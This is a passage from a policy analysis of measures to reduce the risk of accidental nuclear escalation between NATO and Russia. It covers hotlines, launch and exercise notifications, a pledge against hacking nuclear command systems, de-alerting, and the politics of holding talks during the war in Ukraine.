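- Give notice of exercises that involve autonomous or dual-capable systems.
- De-alert nuclear forces, which means making them slower to launch.
- Maintain military contacts, so that officers know each other before a crisis.
- Draw up an agreement on AI modelled on the Vienna Document, under which the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange military information and announce large exercises.

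The AI agreement could begin with voluntary exchanges about how each state keeps humans in control. Gryazin does not want it to require states to disclose sensitive nuclear systems. His minimum standard for human control is that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, can challenge it, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

### What the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group has asked for

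Five years earlier, the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group (EASLG) had made more ambitious proposals in *Advancing Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Region* (2021). It called for regular talks on military incidents, possibly in the NATO-Russia Council, and for a ban on American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles in the region. It also proposed "rules of the road" prohibiting cyber attacks on nuclear facilities, command systems and early-warning systems, and a centre where American, Russian and NATO officers would share data on missile launches.

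In February 2023 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group urged all nuclear-weapon states to conduct fail-safe reviews. A year later, two years into the full-scale war in Ukraine, its *Shrinking the Zone of Confrontation and Competition* (2024) offered principles instead of detailed steps. These still included increasing decision time, which the paper said AI, cyber and hypersonic capabilities could reduce. The group's *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025) asked governments to maintain the moratorium on nuclear tests, conduct fail-safe reviews and reaffirm the principles for the peaceful use of outer space. A new dialogue on space could then lead to limits on testing and deploying anti-satellite weapons.

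Russian participation declined over the same period. The 2021 signatories included Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, and Evgeny Buzhinskiy, a retired lieutenant general. In 2024 the only two people listed under Russia were Gryazin, who already worked for the ELN, and an independent researcher. In 2025 only the researcher was listed. The 2021 statement is therefore better evidence of what well-connected Russians might accept than the 2024 and 2025 statements, but Ivanov and Buzhinskiy signed it before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

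The main proposals need very different amounts of cooperation:

| Measure | Route to escalation it could block | Who must agree | Can the other side check? | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotlines | Leaders misread an incident or believe a fake | Both ends of each line | Yes, with test calls | Open, according to Russia |
| Notice of missile launches | A test looks like an attack | The United States and Russia; others could join | Mostly, with satellites and radars | US–Russian agreement was still in force in early 2025 |
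| Notice of exercises | An exercise looks like preparation for war | NATO states and Russia, or all OSCE states | Partly; troops are visible, software is not | Vienna Document barely works |
| Shared launch data | A false alarm goes uncorrected | The United States, Russia and perhaps NATO | Partly, against its own sensors | Centre agreed in 2000, never opened |
| No cyber interference with NC3 | An intrusion looks like the start of a nuclear attack | The United States and Russia at least | Hardly | No agreement |
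| De-alerting | A leader launches on a false warning | One state alone, or both together | Depends on the method | No joint measure |
| Limits on anti-satellite weapons | A failed satellite looks like the victim of an attack | All states with such weapons | Yes for destructive tests, poorly for lasers and jamming | No agreement |

### Hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their leaders could exchange messages. Moscow later agreed similar lines with Paris and London. NATO and Russia revived a link between their top military leaders in 2015, according to *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with senior American, British and Russian officials. In 2021 Russia proposed another hotline in a draft treaty with NATO. NATO responded positively only to that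 provision of the draft, but the two sides have not set up the hotline.

Most other official contact has stopped. According to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, Russia suspended its mission to NATO and NATO's military liaison mission in Moscow in October 2021, after the alliance expelled Russian diplomats, and told NATO countries to contact the Russian ambassador in Belgium. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said in February 2026 that nobody had closed the military hotlines, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. In October he told journalists that they could guess from the state of relations how much demand there was for the emergency channel, but gave no examples of its use.

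A communication line only helps if both sides answer it. Russia's defence ministry refused American calls for several months after the invasion of Ukraine. But in July 2024 the Russian defence minister, Andrei Belousov, called his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, about a secret Ukrainian operation. Moscow believed that Washington had approved it and that it could lead to a direct confrontation. Austin replied that the United States knew nothing about the plan. Sokov and colleagues say the call shows that Russia can check a suspicion before acting on it.

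A call would help less in the last minutes of a crisis. In the Baltic illustration, the Russian president has ten minutes after the radar warning, and connecting the call, confirming who is speaking and interpreting would all take some of that time. The president would also know that an American leader who had ordered an attack would probably deny it. Sokov and colleagues fear that faster missiles could leave no time for a call at all.

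The same line would be much more useful several hours earlier, when the satellite goes silent or Russian officers find the intrusion. NATO could say that it had not touched the satellite. It could even admit the intrusion and explain its purpose, which would be embarrassing but safer than letting Moscow guess. Gryazin's proposal to write AI and cyber incidents into the crisis procedures is valuable because officers would know in advance that an unexplained network fault is reason enough to call.

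Faked voices and video also make it harder for leaders to know whether a message is genuine. The American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which have exchanged official notifications since 1988, have a dedicated link that they check every two hours. This link would be much harder to fake than an ordinary video call, but it does not connect the two presidents and might not survive a nuclear attack.

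### Notice of launches and exercises

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The agreement is separate from New START, so it did not expire with that treaty. However, it does not cover cruise missiles or shorter-range ballistic missiles, and it does not oblige Russia to notify NATO, Britain or France.

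Sokov and colleagues would like advance notice of launches to cover all ballistic and cruise missiles with a range of at least 300 km, perhaps starting with launches of several missiles at once. Russia is unlikely to announce its strikes on Ukraine a day ahead, so while the war continues such a rule could work only for tests and exercises.

The Vienna Document has similar gaps. It requires states to announce an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves 9,000 troops or more, and it has separate thresholds for equipment such as tanks and artillery. Those thresholds made sense when a surprise attack in Europe needed long columns of vehicles. Today 300 soldiers could launch several thousand drones without coming near the threshold for troops. Under an agreement on AI, observers could count the drones, but they could not tell whether a person or a program was choosing the targets, so states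 would have to take each other's word for it.

The Vienna Document also makes an exception for snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their own troops. Russia has held many large ones, and Sokov and colleagues think these violated the spirit of the document, if not its letter. In 2016 Russia and Belarus rejected NATO's proposals to update it. For exercises with long-range weapons, Sokov and colleagues suggest giving notice six or 12 hours after a snap exercise begins. Commanders could still surprise their own troops, and the other side would soon learn that it was watching an exercise.

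A notice can also be a lie. In early 2022 Russia said its troops in Belarus were taking part in an exercise, and some of them then invaded Ukraine. NATO would have to compare any Russian notice with satellite images, and Russia would do the same with NATO's. A notice is most helpful when other evidence is consistent with it.

In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would work together around the clock and share data from their warning systems. After more than a decade of effort, it had still not opened because of disputes over taxes and liability and Russia's objections to American missile defences. In 2021 the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group wanted to revive the plan with NATO as a third partner, possibly with the centre operating online.

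Such a centre would help most with harmless launches, like the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, and least in a war, when Russian officers might suspect the Americans of sending false data to hide an attack.

### A promise not to hack nuclear systems

The most detailed proposals on cyber operations are in *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They came from a dialogue between American, British and Russian experts that NTI convened with ISKRAN, a Moscow institute that studies the United States and Canada. The experts met in Moscow in 2019 and online in 2020 and 2021. They included Viktor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's land-based nuclear missile forces, and Andrew Futter, the sceptic about new technologies. Participants did not have to endorse every recommendation.

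The report recommends that the United States and Russia:

- refrain from interfering with each other's nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems;
- reduce the entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces;
- improve the cyber security of their own nuclear systems;
- communicate more in times of tension;
- require the same level of approval for a cyber operation that could disrupt nuclear deterrence as for the use of a nuclear weapon;
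- stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks.

The first recommendation is stricter than the rules the EASLG proposed in 2021. Those rules would prohibit cyber attacks on command and warning systems, while NTI's version would also prohibit spying inside them.

Spying can look just like preparation for an attack. An intruder with enough access to copy files from a warning network may also be able to change them. Officers who discover the intruder's code may learn how it got in and that it can receive new instructions, but not whether those instructions will be to keep copying messages or to shut the network down. NTI warns that officers could mistake an attempt to collect data for a hidden "time bomb".

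Governments will still be reluctant to stop. They spy on nuclear forces partly to find out whether an attack is coming, and what they learn can be reassuring. In the autumn of 2022 American officials repeatedly said they had seen no sign of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders do not know whether hacking contributed to that judgement. NTI argues that information from inside these systems would rarely be decisive, so both countries could do without it. This is plausible for states with good satellites. But only the intelligence agencies know what they would be giving up, and they have an interest in exaggerating it.

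Checking that a state has kept its promise would be harder still, because inspectors cannot count copies of a computer program the way they count missile silos. To prove that its own networks contained no American code, Russia would have to search them and publish the results, or let Americans search them and learn how to break in. It would also have to open the files of its hacking units to show that it had planted nothing in American networks. NTI concedes that it may be impossible to verify compliance with confidence.

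Finding no intruder is only weak evidence that Russia is keeping the promise. For example, Washington might think there is a 50% chance that Russia is keeping it, and a 30% chance that American defenders would find a Russian intrusion within a year if there were one. After a year in which they find nothing, Washington should raise its 50% estimate only to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 59%. If they do find an intruder, it may be a third country that never made the promise.

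NTI therefore suggests that each government could start by making its own public pledge. Even an unverified pledge could have some effect at home, because commanders would have to explain why they wanted to break it. The approval rule also works without trust between governments, because each has its own reasons to prevent a junior officer from starting a nuclear crisis.

But the approval rule would have failed in the Baltic illustration, because the NATO cyber unit did not know that the network carried data from missile-warning satellites and so would not have asked for the president's approval. It would have needed a list of Russia's nuclear networks, and only Russia can provide a reliable one. NTI asks both countries to clarify which systems have a nuclear role, but Russia may fear that such a list would show an enemy where to strike. Planners might also assume that they could attack any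 system not on the list, although NTI says it does not mean to permit this.

Reducing entanglement would make the list shorter and clearer. NTI recommends that both countries consider separation while they are replacing old equipment, when changes should cost less. It also recommends making nuclear forces less dependent on civilian infrastructure and on satellite navigation systems such as GPS and Russia's GLONASS. An attack on a power company or a navigation signal would then be less likely to affect nuclear forces by accident.

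NTI weakens its last recommendation with an exception that would let states keep the option of nuclear retaliation for a cyber attack that severely damaged their command or warning systems. The United States had such attacks in mind when it made its 2018 threat, so much of that threat could remain.

### De-alerting

De-alerting nuclear weapons, which means making them slower to launch, is the most direct protection against a mistaken launch. Armed forces can do this in many ways, from locking a switch to storing warheads away from their missiles. If crews need six hours to prepare a missile, a false warning cannot lead to its launch within ten minutes.

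However, a launch delay could weaken deterrence, because missiles in silos are easy to find and an attacker may destroy them before they can launch. The same delay for everyone would weaken Russia's deterrent more than those of NATO's nuclear powers, because Russia relies more on land-based missiles. Britain can accept a delay because an enemy is very unlikely to find its missile submarines, which have normally patrolled at several days' notice to fire since the 1990s.

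De-alerting could also lead both sides to race to put their forces back on alert in a crisis. Suppose each side needs 24 hours to restore its missiles, and one begins in secret. If the other notices after six hours and starts at once, the first side's missiles will be ready six hours before its opponent's. Each government would have a reason to begin early and might mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

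Submarines at sea make those six hours much less valuable because they could still retaliate. The race is most dangerous between states that rely heavily on missiles an enemy can find. De-alerting would be safer if each side kept enough hidden forces to retaliate and chose de-alerting methods that satellites could observe.

Convenient measures tend to be hard to verify. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither government could check whether the other had removed them. Storing warheads separately from their missiles would be easier to verify and slower to reverse, but generals would resist it most for those reasons.

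Gryazin does not say which method he prefers or how to prevent a race. The EASLG made a more cautious request in 2021, asking governments to use their fail-safe reviews to look for ways to increase warning and decision time. A president can gain some time without altering any missiles, for example by adopting a rule never to launch on a warning from only one kind of sensor. The other side could not verify such a rule but would be safer if the president followed it.

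### What if Russia wants the West to be afraid?

These measures help governments that want to avoid a nuclear crisis, but critics say Russia benefits from the fear of one. Loss and Westgaard (2026) argue in *The Bear With The Bomb* that Russia's nuclear weapons have already made Western leaders hesitate to send Ukraine certain weapons or relax the limits on their use. They also believe Russia is ready to fight a limited nuclear war. In May 2026, Russia moved some warheads to Belarus, and the two countries held nuclear exercises with 64,000 personnel and more than 200 missile launchers.

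Some Russians openly defend this use of fear. Sergei Karaganov, a prominent Russian foreign-policy expert, argued in 2023 that Russia needed to make the West fear nuclear war again, though other Russian specialists publicly disagreed. If the main danger is a deliberate Russian decision, hotlines and notices do not address it.

Sokov and colleagues accept much of this. They write that risk reduction cannot make an intentional war less likely. They also doubt that Russia will do serious work on new measures while it is fighting in Ukraine, because good communications could make its threats less credible. Their doubt is consistent with official Russian policy in talks among the five recognised nuclear powers, which is to discuss the "root causes" of the conflict before any further technical steps.

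Suppose, using invented figures, that deliberate decisions account for 80% of the risk of nuclear use and mistakes for 20%. Joint measures that halved the chance of a mistake would cut the total risk by 10%, which is worth the cost of some telephone lines and staff. But if the measures also encouraged Russia to make bolder threats, and those threats made deliberate use one-eighth more likely, the benefit would disappear.

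There is little sign of such an effect so far. Russia has abandoned arms control treaties but kept most of its bilateral arrangements with the United States for preventing nuclear war by mistake. It notified Washington before the first Oreshnik strike, though the strike still frightened people in Europe. Belousov's call to Austin also came during the war. Moscow seems to want to make its opponents fear escalation without losing control of it, so it has a reason to keep a few reliable channels open.

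Deliberate threats also make mistakes more dangerous, because a false alarm could do more harm when a president has put nuclear forces on alert to frighten NATO. Russia's use of fear is a good reason to expect only modest agreements, but safeguards against mistakes would still be useful.

### Would talks reward nuclear threats?

A related objection is that Moscow will make more threats if NATO offers talks after each one. In the fictional Kaliningrad crisis, the allies lowered the immediate danger by postponing their nuclear exercise, but Russia might have concluded that the next threat would work too. China has a similar objection to American proposals for guardrails, which it has called "conflict enablers" because it thinks they would make aggressive American policies safer to pursue.

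Whether talks reward Russia depends on what NATO gives up in them. Cancelling exercises, withdrawing troops or stopping arms deliveries in exchange for calmer language would give Russia an advantage over Ukraine or the Baltic states, but a working telephone line would not. Standing rules reduce the problem, because announcing every exercise in advance is not a concession to the latest threat. The EASLG complained in 2021 that governments were treating dialogue as "a reward, not a tool", and in 2024 it wanted crisis talks to deal with dangerous military activities, not send political signals.

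Ellison and Tielemans (2026), analysts at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argue that stable deterrence requires Russia's leaders to feel safe enough not to consider a first strike on Europe. This is a further reason for NATO and Russia to talk, though they acknowledge that reassuring Russia after its invasion of Ukraine is politically toxic. Their argument supports reducing Moscow's fear of a surprise attack, but not accepting its demands about Ukraine.

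East and West did much of the work on the Stockholm Document of 1986, the predecessor of the Vienna Document, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, which is some encouragement for talks today. But Sokov and colleagues point out that each side had by then broadly accepted that it could not change the division of Europe by force. Russia is now fighting to change a border, so negotiators may start from less agreement.

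### What role could NATO play?

NATO can do only part of this work. It has no nuclear arsenal, and the United States, Britain and France set the alert levels of their own forces. Their intelligence agencies would also have to keep any promise about hacking. NATO could answer a military hotline and announce its exercises, and its members could agree on who may speak for them in an emergency.

Agreeing on a speaker matters because a crisis could start between Russia and a single ally. In 2023 Estonia announced plans to extend its control over shipping into international waters in the Baltic Sea, and consulted others only afterwards. It did not carry out the plans. Sokov and colleagues want to connect NATO's headquarters to a permanent network that would first link the five recognised nuclear powers, so that Moscow could quickly ask about such an incident.

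Bianco and Paul's 2024 report also suggests a new role for NATO's Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, a panel of outside experts that normally advises the alliance on how to benefit from innovation. The panel could examine which combinations of NATO's own technologies might alarm Russia, such as a cyber operation near the front during an exercise with dual-capable aircraft. NATO could begin this work without asking Russia, and would learn what it most needs to explain to Russia.

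Gryazin would like the five nuclear powers to develop a common agenda on human control, AI incidents and AI-generated assessments in warning systems. Sokov and colleagues expect little from the five-power forum beyond useful contacts, since it does not negotiate agreements. Gryazin prefers the OSCE for discussing conventional exercises, but it works by consensus, so either Russia or Ukraine could block a decision.

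US diplomacy may create a new opening. According to Vesti, on 6 November 2026 President Trump's envoy, Jared Kushner, described five parts of a future Russia-NATO arrangement: permanent communication channels, regular consultations, more military transparency, mutual steps to prevent escalation and a long-term European security system. Sputnik's *Kushner Views Russia-NATO Council as Model for European Security Negotiations* (2026), citing a Washington Post columnist, reports that he sees the Russia-NATO Council as a model for negotiations on European security. Later that month, Kushner said that Russia, NATO and Europe would need emergency hotlines after the war, according to Kommersant.

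Kushner's list resembles what the EASLG proposed in 2021, but it depends on a peace settlement and on the consent of all 32 NATO members. The NATO-Russia Council is also an awkward model, since it last met in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine. Regular meetings could not stop Russia from choosing to invade, but they might still help the two sides avoid a war that neither wants.

Gryazin's simplest proposal could start now, before any settlement. Officers at both ends of the existing military line could hold regular test calls and measure how long it takes to reach someone authorized to explain what their forces are doing.
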